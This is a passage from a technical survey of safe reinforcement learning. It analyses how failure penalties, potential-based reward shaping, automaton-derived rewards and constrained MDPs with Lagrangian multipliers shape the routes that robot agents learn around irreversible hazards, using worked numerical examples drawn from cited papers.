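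The two constrained methods had a cost limit of 0, the best setting that Nangue Tasse and colleagues found. The researchers also tried 25, a common setting for the original benchmark, but that limit has no effect in the hard version, where episodes end at the first collision and can't accumulate a cost above 1. The comparison at 0 is meaningful, but it doesn't show how much learning the penalty helped. Plain TRPO had a fixed penalty of 1, and a fixed penalty of 5 or 10 might have done as well as the learned one.

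The failure rate also counts only collisions, so a robot that stood still would have had a failure rate of zero. The returns and the example trajectories, in which the robot reaches goals, are evidence that it did not avoid collisions by standing still.

In the original PointGoal1, a robot can drive through a hazard and continue. The agent received the learned penalty on every unsafe step. It still had fewer violations than the other methods, but it struggled to collect reward. The theory doesn't cover this case because the unsafe states don't end the run. A third environment, Pillar, has one large hazard between the robot and the goal. The experiments there tested the learned penalty under noise and didn't compare it with the other methods. In five runs at each of the slip probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.5, failures and returns barely changed, which may be due more to the simple layout than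 to the algorithm.

### Falling in simulation

Most of an agent's failures can also happen in a learned model. Thomas and colleagues fit several models of the dynamics to real experience, start from states that the robot has visited, and simulate ten steps ahead. These simulated steps make up 90% of the data in each update. When a step ends in an unsafe state, the algorithm gives that state a value of −C/(1 − γ), which is −100C at their γ of 0.99. A simulated fall can then lower the value of an action before the real robot has fallen that way.

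The experiments used Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and Cheetah-no-flip, in which a running robot fails when its head touches the ground. Any failure ends the episode. Each method was trained five times, and its return was plotted against the total number of violations since training began. This total includes the failures an agent needs in order to learn, which a failure rate for the finished policy would leave out.

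The paper's algorithm matched or exceeded the returns of four model-free safety methods with far fewer violations. But those methods don't use a model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A cleaner test is to run the same algorithm with C = 0, which gives failure a value of 0. This version learned about as efficiently as the original but had more violations. Another baseline kept C at 0 and restored the alive bonus, the hidden penalty described earlier. The paper plots this baseline's results but draws no separate conclusion from them.

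Thomas and colleagues also fixed C at several values instead of calculating it. A larger C led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward, the same tradeoff as in the lava grid. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, where the same safe policy is best for every C above the threshold, so any slowdown beyond that point must come from the learning process.

For three of the competing methods, they had to tune a weight on safety, choosing from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The best choice depended heavily on the task:

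| Method | Hopper | Cheetah-no-flip | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian relaxation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| SQRL, which also filters out risky actions | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| RCPO, which subtracts estimated risk from the reward | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The first two methods adjust the weight during training, so it is probably only a starting value. Even so, one method needed a weight a thousand times larger on Hopper than on Ant, although both robots fail by falling over.

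### Why large penalties slow learning

Suppose the short route has a 1% risk of failure and success gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, any penalty above 16.4 makes the long route best, so a designer might choose 20. The robot uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, as in the lava grid, so each result moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the new target. After many successes, the estimate for the short route is close to 1. One failure lowers it to about −1.1, below the long route's value of 0.826, so the robot switches to the long route. After 24 successful exploratory tries of the short route, the estimate is above 0.826 again, and the robot returns to the short route until the next failure, on average 100 tries later.

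A penalty of 1,000 lowers the estimate to about −99, but 61 successes are enough to undo this. For the effect to last through 100 successes, the penalty would have to be about 65,000. Convergence proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the learning rate shrinks toward zero, so the estimate settles at its true average. With the constant rates common in practice, the estimate keeps fluctuating, and a larger penalty makes the fluctuations wider.

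Neural networks add a further difficulty, because changing the estimate for one state also changes it for similar states. Thomas and colleagues train on batches of 256 records and minimise the squared error. With C = 1, an unexpected failure can produce an error of around 100. If the other 255 records each have an error of 1, the failure contributes about 40 times as much to the total squared error as the others combined. *Viability of Future Actions* warns that a very high penalty may cause numerical instability in such networks, although theory suggests choosing the highest possible one.

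The same paper shows why a low penalty isn't a simple remedy. Its experiments on a grid with a cliff varied α, the weight on unpredictable actions, and measured the smallest penalty that keeps the agent's most likely actions safe. As α rose, any fixed penalty eventually became too small. Some algorithms, including the one Thomas and colleagues use, adjust α automatically, so a penalty that is large enough at one stage of training may be too small at another.

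Early failures can also end useful exploration. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 for leaving the safe set. To avoid poor initial exploration, it starts its penalised quadrotor drone from a policy that can already follow a flight path. An untrained drone would leave the safe set often and could learn that most actions are bad before it found any good ones.

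In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a target without hitting pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without a warning signal near the pillars had a collision rate of 100%. The arm loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, and a collision subtracts only 0.2 by default. If the preliminary runs used similar values, crashing early stopped these losses for a small penalty, and the agent may have learned exactly what the reward favoured. The paper instead treats the result as a failure to learn. The final version lets the arm pass through pillars and continue, which helps it learn but means that a run can reach the target after an irreversible violation.

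A penalty has no effect until the agent has received it. If the short route carries a 1% risk per trip, 37% of robots that take it 100 times never meet the hazard, and even a penalty of a million does not change what they learn. A model-free agent must therefore fail before it can learn to avoid the hazard, and rare failures take the longest to discover. Simulated failures reduce the number of real ones needed, but the models must first be trained on enough real experience to predict a fall.

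### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent results differ on how sensitive learning is to the penalty, and much of the difference seems to come from what other safeguards the agent has. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) tried penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for invalid actions on Ant and a version of Hopper. Returns and the share of valid actions hardly changed. But the largest penalty was only four times the smallest, and the method also rejects invalid actions, so the penalty isn't the only safeguard.

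*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) found larger differences. Its method corrects unsafe actions before they take effect and trains a separate network to predict the penalties for them. On a pendulum and one other task, every penalty weight tested gave stable learning and fewer corrections. A quadrotor task needed the higher weights. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a low weight worked best. The actions that make the fastest progress in that task are usually unsafe, so the penalty discourages actions that the task reward encourages.

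In some algorithms, the size of the penalty cancels out. *TAP* (2026) examines GRPO, an algorithm common in language-model training, which attempts a task several times and standardises the rewards within each group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose one of G attempts ends in a violation with reward −p and the others earn 1. The mean is 1 − (1 + p)/G and the standard deviation is (1 + p)√(G − 1)/G, so the violating attempt scores

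−√(G − 1),

whatever p is. In a group of eight, it scores −2.65 and each of the others 0.38, for a penalty of 1 or of 1,000.

The agents in this study could check for danger before acting, but checking slightly reduced their reward. Suppose four of the eight attempts check. If no attempt ends in a violation, the four that checked score −1 each and the four that didn't score +1, however small the reduction. If one unchecked attempt ends in a violation and the penalty is large, the four that checked score about 0.38 each. A group without a violation therefore discourages checking with a total weight of 4, while a group with one violation encourages it with a weight of only 1.5, so about 73% of groups would need a violation before checking became more common. When the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8 in the experiments, most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation,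 and the agents still rarely checked. The threshold inequality for p doesn't apply to this kind of algorithm, because the algorithm no longer maximises the expected return.

The size of the other rewards relative to the penalty also matters. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises rule violations that a program can verify, removed the reward for completing the task and kept only the penalty. Task success fell to zero in every training run because the policy learned to avoid penalties without doing anything useful, like the robot that waits forever.

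### How few of these tests use automata

Neither Nangue Tasse and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues use a temporal logic formula or an automaton. In their experiments, failure depends only on the environment's current state, as in G ¬h. One could apply their methods to a product MDP by treating *failed* as another unsafe end state, but the experiments don't cover specifications where entering a cell causes failure only at some stages of the task.

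Researchers who use automata tend to choose one penalty and keep it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) gives −1 for reaching a sink and 1 for each visit to an accepting state. It calls the penalty important in practice because it lets the agent learn from unsuccessful episodes too. If a finite run can satisfy the formula, the penalty is as large as the reward for success. If the formula requires visiting accepting states infinitely often, an agent that visits one at every step has a return of 100 at γ = 0.99, and the penalty is only 1% of that return. The experiments train one policy on many formulas, so the same penalty has quite different effects within a single training run.

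*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) fixes the reward at a constant ζ, which is zero or negative, for the rest of a run after a safety violation. At γ = 0.99, a ζ of −0.1 is equivalent to a single penalty of 10, so the choice between zero and a small negative constant matters. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to detect violations but adjusts the weight given to those violations during training.

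*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) comes closest to testing a range of penalty sizes on temporal logic tasks. It uses a version of LTL for finite runs. Its policy is a neural network that predicts whole trajectories, and a weight α determines how strongly training favours trajectories that satisfy the formula. For G ¬bomb (never reach a bomb), small values of α did not improve safety, but larger values did. At α = 0.8, the policy satisfied the formula and reached the goal more often, and had a higher return. When the formula also required reaching the goal, the satisfaction rate was substantially lower. These results are preliminary, and α changes the training objective directly instead of adding a negative reward at failure.

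Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid testing many penalty sizes. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplements six methods for training agents on LTL instructions and compares them on general success, planning ahead and the number of propositions, but not on penalty size. On one navigation task, its software trains ten copies of an agent in 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code. At that speed, testing ten penalties with ten training runs each would take 37 minutes.

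## Can the agent be warned before failure without changing which policy is best?

An agent that loses reward only on entering a failure state learns about its mistake late. For example, a robot penalized for stepping onto sheet ice receives the penalty only when it can no longer avoid failure. Reward shaping gives the agent an earlier signal by adding rewards along the way, such as a small penalty for each step toward the hazard. This can backfire if the agent pursues the added rewards instead of its original goal.

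Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of added reward that doesn't change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, shows how other added rewards can change it, using a simulated bicycle from earlier research. The agent riding the bicycle received a reward for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of −1, and a move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. With an extra penalty of 3 for each move back, the total is −2, the same as without the bonus.

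### Rewards that cancel

The general rule uses a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, discount the move that leaves state sₜ by γᵗ and add up the shaping rewards of the first N moves:

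Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the terms for the two ends. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as the run continues. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their order stays the same.

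Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward without the form of F may make a suboptimal policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result, showing that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even if the best policy has to stay the same only in a much smaller set of environments.

An explicit penalty p on entering *failed* can't be written as a potential-based shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), when γ is below 1. The robot can stay in the start cell without penalty, so γΦ − Φ must be 0 there, which means Φ is 0. The potential of *failed* is also 0, because the robot incurs no further penalty after entering it. Moving from the start cell to *failed* would then give a shaping reward of 0, not −p. The penalty therefore changes the objective, though a small one may leave the choice of route unchanged.

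### A negative potential at the failure state

Suppose a designer nevertheless tries to deter failure through the potential, by giving every pair that contains *failed* a potential of −M and every other pair 0. The move into the failure state then has a shaping reward of −γM. Each later step in the failure state has

γ(−M) − (−M) = M(1 − γ),

which is positive. From the moment of entry, the discounted total is

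−γM + γM(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −γM + γM = 0.

The agent loses reward on entry and gradually gets all of it back. With M = 100 and γ = 0.99, it loses 99 at once and then gains 1 per step. In discounted terms, it has recovered almost two thirds of the loss after 100 further steps and nearly all of it after 500.

The agent recovers the penalty only if γ is below 1 and the run continues after failure. If γ is 1, M(1 − γ) is 0 and the agent recovers nothing, which is why the version of the theorem in Klassen's slides requires the absorbing state to have a potential of 0 when there is no discounting. Most training programs, however, stop the run at failure.

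Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the remaining term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes when the run stops. The agent's choices affect this term because they determine where the run ends. In his example, an agent can finish in a state worth 0 with potential 1,000 or in a state worth 100 with potential 10. With shaping, the last move is worth 1,000γ for the first state and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the state worth 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

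He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends. In earlier work he had suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but that isn't enough. The sum then stops one move earlier and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between runs.

For the robot, with M = 10, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, the treatment of the ending determines which route is best:

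| After failure | Short route | Long route | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run continues forever | 0.891 | 0.818 | Short |
| The run ends, potential stays at −10 | −0.099 | 0.818 | Long |
| The run ends, potential reset to 0 | 0.891 | 0.818 | Short |
| The run continues to step 200 and ends there, potential stays at −10 | 0.757 | 0.818 | Long |

In the second row, the leftover term equals an explicit penalty of 10 on entry. The robot now avoids the hazard because the potential acts as a penalty, and a designer who forgets the reset may be pleased with this result. However, the thresholds for penalties still apply, so with M = 0.5 the robot would go back to the short route. In the last row, the time limit stops the refund before it is complete.

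The same arithmetic applies to the alive bonus, because adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ). If the program doesn't reset this potential when a run ends in a fall, it remains as the hidden penalty described earlier.

Grześ applies his rule to runs that a time limit cuts off as well. This is right if the program treats the cut-off as a true ending with a value of zero. If it bootstraps instead, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, it should keep the ordinary potential of the last state. With shaping, the estimate for s′ is already lower by Φ(s′), so the target is

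r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[v(s′) − Φ(s′)],

and the two terms with Φ(s′) cancel. A program that bootstraps and also resets the potential would introduce an error of −γΦ(s′).

### A penalty that wears off

If shaping doesn't change which policy is best, it can only change how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial value estimates are raised by each state's potential. Giving *failed* a potential of −10 therefore has the same effect as starting the robot's estimates for that state 10 lower and letting experience correct them.

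Suppose the program simulates the failure state, with one action available there, and uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Each step in *failed* multiplies the estimate by 0.999. After about 2,600 such steps, the estimate has risen from −10 to −0.74, and the short route becomes attractive again. Until then, the potential deters the robot much as a penalty would. The deterrent may last if the robot avoids the hazard so consistently that it never corrects the estimate, but then it has failed to learn the best policy under its reward.

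A better use of shaping is to shorten the time between a mistake and its signal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives each state the highest return achievable from it. If success is the only reward, the ice and the failure state both have a value of 0. Suppose the cell beside the ice has a value of 0.9. Stepping onto the ice then has a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the slide into the hazard that follows has a shaping reward of 0. The robot receives the penalty at the step where it could still have acted differently, and it doesn't have to fail repeatedly before the hazard's low value reaches its estimate for the ice.

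The same potential also steers the robot away from the long route. At γ = 0.99, the start is worth 0.891 because the short route is best, and the first cell of the long route is worth 0.826. Moving from the start to that cell earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.826 − 0.891 = −0.073, while the shaping and success rewards on the short route have an expected total of 0. Perfect shaping therefore helps the robot learn the short route faster, even though that route has a 10% risk of permanent failure.

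### Penalising departures from a safe region

Designers rarely know the optimal value function, so some researchers compute a potential from the formula. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, start from a safety formula and find its almost-sure winning region. This is the set of state–action pairs from which the agent can still keep the formula true with probability 1. Under the robot's weak formula, ¬h W g, waiting and taking the long route belong to the region, but taking the short route doesn't. The potential is

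Φ(s, a) = C inside the region, and d(s, a) < C outside it.

The agent loses reward when it leaves the region, possibly well before any violation, and regains it on return. In one example, a cleaning robot is instructed to keep a person in view. If the person could step into a side room and disappear, the potential drops while they are still visible.

Jiang and colleagues maximise average reward per step. The shaping rewards over n steps add up to a difference between two potentials, and this difference divided by n goes to zero as n grows, so shaping doesn't change the long-run average. A one-time penalty for entering a forbidden state, however large, doesn't change it either, so a designer who uses average reward has to lower the reward on every step after failure.

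Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent needs an extra step to recover the best policy. The shaped estimates converge to Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), where Q* is the original value of each action. Actions inside the region have the higher potential, so their shaped estimates are lower. An agent that chose the highest Q̂ would be biased toward the actions that the formula is meant to discourage. Jiang and colleagues choose the action with the highest Q̂ + Φ, which restores the original order of the actions. This also makes the advice effective from the first step, when all estimates are still 0 and the choice depends only on Φ.

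In the experiments, the formula is advice that the best policy may have to violate. One robot was told to "always stay in the kitchen". When only the kitchen needed cleaning, a robot with a shield that kept it there did well from the start, and a robot with shaping soon caught up. Both learned much faster than a robot without advice. When parts of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shielded robot never discovered this, but the robot with shaping learned to clean there too. The learning curves are averages over 100 runs. Results were similar for a cart balancing a pole, where the advice was to stay within either an accurate range of positions (−2.4 to 2.4) or an inaccurate one (−2 to 2).

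An agent can still behave badly during training even if shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In one scenario, rubbish appeared only near the person, and the learning curves with shaping stayed below the optimum because the robot kept losing sight of the person while exploring.

The method also doesn't represent a violation as permanent. Jiang and colleagues' potential depends on the environment state and action but not on the automaton state, so a robot that leaves the kitchen and returns recovers the full potential, even though it has permanently violated "always stay in the kitchen". This works when the specification is advice about where to look for work. If violating the specification matters in itself, the potential would need to depend on the automaton state as well.

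### Potentials for progress through the automaton

Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic*, use the automaton to encourage progress. They start from a reward like that of Bozkurt and colleagues, with 1 − r_F in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, and add a potential:

Φ = η(1 − r_F) if the agent has not yet visited the automaton state in the current round, and 0 otherwise.

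Here η is a positive constant that the designer chooses, and a round ends when the agent has visited every accepting set. The initial state and all sinks always have a potential of 0, so the robot receives no warning when it moves from *pending* to *failed*; it only loses the reward it could have earned later.

A worked example from Cai and colleagues suggests that this reward shaping can change the optimal policies, although they cite the theorem of Ng and colleagues to argue that it does not. An agent moves through automaton states q₀, q₁ and q₂. With η = 1, it receives γ_F(1 − r_F) on entering q₁ and again on entering q₂, where γ_F is the discount factor outside accepting states. With a true potential, the agent would lose on leaving q₁ what it had gained on entering it. Here, the program has by then marked q₁ as visited and lowered its potential to 0, so the agent keeps the bonus.

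With r_F = 0.99 and γ_F = 0.9999, each bonus is about 0.01, while satisfying the formula earns a total of about 1, so the bonuses are too small to matter in most tasks. But suppose one policy always reaches q₁ and q₂ and then fails, while another has a 1% chance of satisfying the formula and otherwise fails immediately. The first policy earns 0.02 and the second about 0.01, so the agent prefers the first, even though it never satisfies the formula.

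Their experiments compare a separate neural network for each automaton state with a single network for all of them, and don't test the shaping. Over 200 runs per task, the separate networks succeeded every time on all six tasks. The single network never succeeded on three of the tasks and succeeded in 23.5% to 77.5% of runs on the others. The printed formulas also contain an error that matters for irreversibility. They require ¬G unsafe ("not always unsafe"), which a robot satisfies by being safe once. The description makes clear that the intended condition is G ¬unsafe.

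### Imagined failure as a source of guidance

Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, compute the potential by treating the automaton as a small random process and calculating how much reward it would collect. They initially assume that each automaton state moves to each of its possible successors with equal probability, then gradually replace this assumption with observed frequencies as the agent gathers experience. The reward uses eventual discounting, which discounts only at accepting states.

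For the robot at γ = 0.99, *satisfied* has a potential of 100 and *failed* has a potential of 0. The imagined process is equally likely to end in either state from *pending*, so *pending* has a potential of 50. Moving from *pending* to *failed* therefore subtracts 50 from the reward immediately, even if the robot has never failed before.

Without a discount outside accepting states, though, the shaping rewards need not cancel. The guarantee of Bagatella and colleagues covers only policies under which the product of all discounts goes to zero, which means that the run keeps accepting forever. They acknowledge that it may fail in a random environment with a sink. A calculation with their formula shows how:

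| Option | Original return | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 100 | 49 |
| Short route | 90 | 39.1 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble with a 30% chance of success, otherwise failure | 30 | −20.3 |

Successful and failed runs both lose the 50 that *pending* was worth, but a waiting run stays in *pending* and loses nothing. The order of the two routes is unchanged. If both routes are closed and only the gamble remains, the gamble is better under the original reward, but waiting is better under the shaped reward. With these initial potentials, the robot attempts the task only if its chance of success is above about 51%. Experience lowers the potential of *pending* toward the true odds, which brings waiting and the gamble close to a tie but doesn't clearly restore the original preference.

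The method needs a failure state, but some formulas have none. For "visit a, then b, then c", nothing can go permanently wrong, and the imagined process eventually reaches acceptance from every state. Since time before acceptance isn't discounted, all states have the same value of 1/(1 − γ), and the potential gives no guidance. Bagatella and colleagues therefore add a virtual sink that the process can enter from any state. Under the initial assumption, each stage that remains before acceptance halves the potential, so every step forward earns a reward. Because the real agent never enters the sink, the estimated probability of entering it falls toward zero during training. When they left out the sink, the agent learned no faster than one without shaping.

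In grid tasks where the agent had to follow a corridor of 7, 9 or 11 cells without stepping outside, it learned faster with this method than without shaping, with a bonus for rarely visited automaton states, or with Voloshin and colleagues' relabelling of past experience. The difference was greatest where random exploration seldom succeeded. The bonus also reduced violations quickly, but with it the agent took longer to reach the goal reliably. The method kept most of its advantage when the environment repeated the previous action in one step out of ten. Relabelling worked as well as the method when the agent could reach all the relevant zones without much exploration. On simulated robots, including a four-legged one with 12 joints, the results were noisier, and the method was clearly useful only on the harder tasks.

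### When rewards for progress make failure attractive

Other methods deliberately give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) aims to have the agent complete as much of a task as it can, even when it can't finish. It assigns each automaton state a distance to acceptance, which counts the remaining transitions and gives more weight to those that fewer label sets trigger. In the paper's example, a robot must collect an orange and a blue flag without touching a yellow one. The initial state has a distance of 2, a state with one flag collected has 1, and the trap state has 15.

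Their progression reward pays for every reduction in distance and gives 0 for an increase, so moving into the trap costs nothing. Their hybrid reward adds a cost for every step that leaves the automaton state unchanged, in proportion to that state's distance. At γ = 0.9 and with episodes of up to 25 steps, three policies have these returns:

| Policy | Progression | Hybrid | Hybrid after one update |
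|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the blue flag in 10 steps, then run out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 | −0.52 |
| Collect both flags in 20 steps | 0.34 | −1.33 | 12.97 |
| Touch the yellow flag after 5 steps | 0 | −0.69 | −0.35 |

Under the hybrid reward, the best of the three options is to fail as quickly as possible. The distance of 15 was meant to mark the trap as the worst state, but the episode ends when the robot enters it, so the robot never receives the penalty. If the program simulated the trap until step 25, the robot would lose 1.5 on each remaining step, and the return for touching the yellow flag would be about −8.5. The same reward can thus make failure the best option or by far the worst, depending on whether the episode ends in the trap, which the formula doesn't specify.

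Kwon and colleagues solve the problem by changing the reward during training. If the agent succeeds too rarely, the program adds a large number θ to the distance of every state that is no closer to acceptance than the closest the agent has come so far, and it divides the step costs by θ. In the last column, θ is 100, so the final flag is worth about 101 instead of 1, which outweighs everything else.

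They prove that after enough updates, some optimal policy makes the best possible progress. They define progress by the closest automaton state that a policy can reach, however unlikely it is to get there. The robot's short and long routes both count as perfect because both can reach *satisfied*. Under the progression reward, updates multiply the reward for success on both routes by the same factor, so at γ = 0.99 the robot keeps taking the short route no matter how often the program updates the reward.

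The experiments covered two grid worlds, a box of moving balls and a simulated running robot, with ten trials per method. The adaptive rewards generally led to earlier and higher success than potential-based shaping, except in a noisy version of one grid world. The advantage was largest when the task was impossible to finish. Kwon and colleagues explain that potential-based methods can't distinguish good endings from bad ones, because completing a subgoal and hitting an obstacle have the same potential. This limitation follows from the guarantee, since shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged must treat two endings equally if the original reward does.

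### Graded warnings

The automaton changes state only when a label changes, so a potential based on it alone can't warn a robot that is drifting toward the hazard. Robustness is a finer signal that measures how far a run is from violating the formula. For G ¬h, robustness is the robot's smallest distance from the hazard during the run, with a negative sign if the robot went inside. Kwon and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Li and colleagues as one of the first to turn temporal logic into rewards, using robustness for a version of the logic on finite runs.

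Maximising expected robustness is a different objective from maximising the satisfaction probability. Suppose one policy always passes the hazard at a distance of 1 metre. A second policy stays 5 metres away in nine runs out of ten but ends up 1 metre inside the hazard in the tenth. The first has an expected robustness of 1, and the second has 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. An agent maximising expected robustness therefore chooses the second policy, even though it fails in a tenth of its runs, because the wide margin in the other runs outweighs the violations.

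If the designer rewards the robot's current distance from the hazard at each step, a violation also no longer lowers the reward permanently, because the reward recovers as soon as the robot leaves the hazard. The automaton can prevent this by keeping the reward low after a violation, as *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* does with the constant reward ζ.

Using the distance as a potential avoids both problems. At γ = 0.99, a step from 3 metres to 2 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02, and the step back earns +0.97. Their discounted total is −0.06, the same as for standing still at 3 metres for two steps. The robot gets a negative reward whenever it moves closer, but its best policy stays the same if the potential is 0 wherever a run ends.

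A learned estimate of danger can serve the same purpose where distance is a poor guide, for instance on ice. But if the program subtracts the estimate from the reward, as RCPO does, the warning alone can change which policy is best. The agent then loses λm on every step, where m is the minimum failure probability of the state it enters. On the two-step version of the short route, the halfway cell has m = 0.1. With λ = 1 and no penalty on the failure state itself, the short route's value is 0.882 − 0.099 = 0.783, so the long route, at 0.818, becomes best. A robot that could pause in the halfway cell would also lose λm again on every step it stayed there, although pausing adds no risk.

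With −λm as a potential, the robot loses 0.099λ on entering the halfway cell and gains 0.1λ one step later, and the two cancel after discounting. A false alarm in the estimate therefore slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. The false alarm would remain part of the objective if the program subtracted it from the reward directly.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts another kind of added signal, bonuses that encourage exploration, into a potential-based form. In tests on a grid with a cliff and another with a locked door, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

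The refund appears to reward failure. The robot loses 0.99λ when it steps onto the ice, where m is already 1. When it slides into the hazard and the run ends, the potential returns to 0 and the robot receives +λ. Removing the refund would turn the warning into a penalty. A designer who wants a penalty can keep the refund and add an explicit penalty of λ for failure. With λ = 10, the robot then loses 9.9 on stepping onto the ice and gains 0.1 on sliding into the hazard. The penalty determines which policy is best, and the shaping delivers almost all of it at the step that makes failure certain.

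## When does a separate constraint do better than a penalty?

A designer who penalises failure has to say how bad it is in units of reward, and the right number depends on risks and distances that are usually unknown before training. With a constraint, the designer instead specifies how much failure is acceptable. A constrained MDP adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return within that limit. If entering *failed* costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected undiscounted total cost is the probability of failure, so d = 0.05 limits that probability to 5%.

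### How the weight adjusts itself

Many constrained methods turn the problem back into one with a penalty. They use the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = G(π) − λ[F(π) − d],

where G(π) is the expected return of policy π, F(π) is its expected cost, and λ ≥ 0 is a weight called the multiplier. For a fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary penalty of size λ, because the term λd is the same for every policy. However, the program changes λ during training. Zhang and colleagues update it after each change of policy by the rule

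λ ← max(0, λ + α(F − d)),

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls while the cost is below it.

At γ = 0.99, the robot's discounted cost is 0.099 on the short route and 0 on the long one. Suppose d = 0, α = 1, and the robot always finds the best policy for the current λ. The weight λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.099 per update. At the eighth update it passes 0.74, the threshold calculated earlier, and the robot switches to the long route. The cost is now 0, so λ stays at 0.79, a sufficient penalty that the program found without anyone calculating it.

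With a limit of 0.05, λ doesn't settle. After 16 updates it reaches 0.784 and the robot takes the long route. The cost is then below the limit, so λ falls to 0.734 and the robot returns to the short route, and it keeps alternating between the two from then on. The best policy within the limit takes the short route in about half of all runs, but the robot matches this only on average over training. The final policy either exceeds the limit or is more cautious than necessary.

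A limit of 0.1 has no effect. The short route is within it, so λ stays at 0 and the robot accepts a 10% risk even though the long route has none. Unlike a penalty, the constraint gives the robot no reason to reduce risk that is already within the limit. A constraint on failure also doesn't ensure that the robot reaches the goal. If the long route is closed and the limit is 0, waiting is the only policy allowed, so λ rises until it passes 9 and the robot stops trying to reach the goal.

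### "Never" and "at most this often"

Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show that a penalty can't reliably produce a policy with a limited amount of risk. In the safe state, one action keeps the agent there and earns nothing. The other earns a reward of 1 but leads to the failure state, where the agent incurs a penalty p. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01.

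Let θ be the probability that the agent takes the risky action. Without the penalty, its return is γθ = 0.1θ. Its discounted risk is also 0.1θ, so the best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1. The penalty arrives one step after the reward and therefore counts a tenth as much, which makes the penalised return

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, and the agent always fails. If p is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0. At exactly 10, every θ gives a return of 0, so the desired policy scores no better than one that always fails or one that never fails.

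The tie in this example occurs more generally. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic best policy, and a randomised policy can be equally good only if the actions it mixes have equal value. The best policy under a positive risk limit generally has to randomise, so the matching penalty must be the one that makes those actions tie. The strong duality theorem guarantees that such a penalty exists and that at least one policy solves both problems, but other solutions of the penalised problem may exceed the risk limit.

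This difficulty disappears when the limit is zero. The agent must stay in states from which it can avoid failure forever, and within those states the problem is an ordinary MDP with a deterministic best policy. If the environment is deterministic and the time to failure is bounded, any penalty above the finite threshold described earlier gives the same best policies as the constraint.

The example also shows that a limit on discounted risk may do little to limit the actual chance of failure. The policy with θ = 0.1 meets a limit of 0.01, yet it fails in one run out of ten when the agent chooses only once. If the agent chooses again at every step it spends in the safe state, its discounted risk is 0.1θ/[1 − 0.1(1 − θ)], which equals the limit when θ = 1/11. But an agent with this policy is certain to fail eventually. For a specification such as G ¬h, a designer would need to limit the undiscounted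 probability of ever reaching h.

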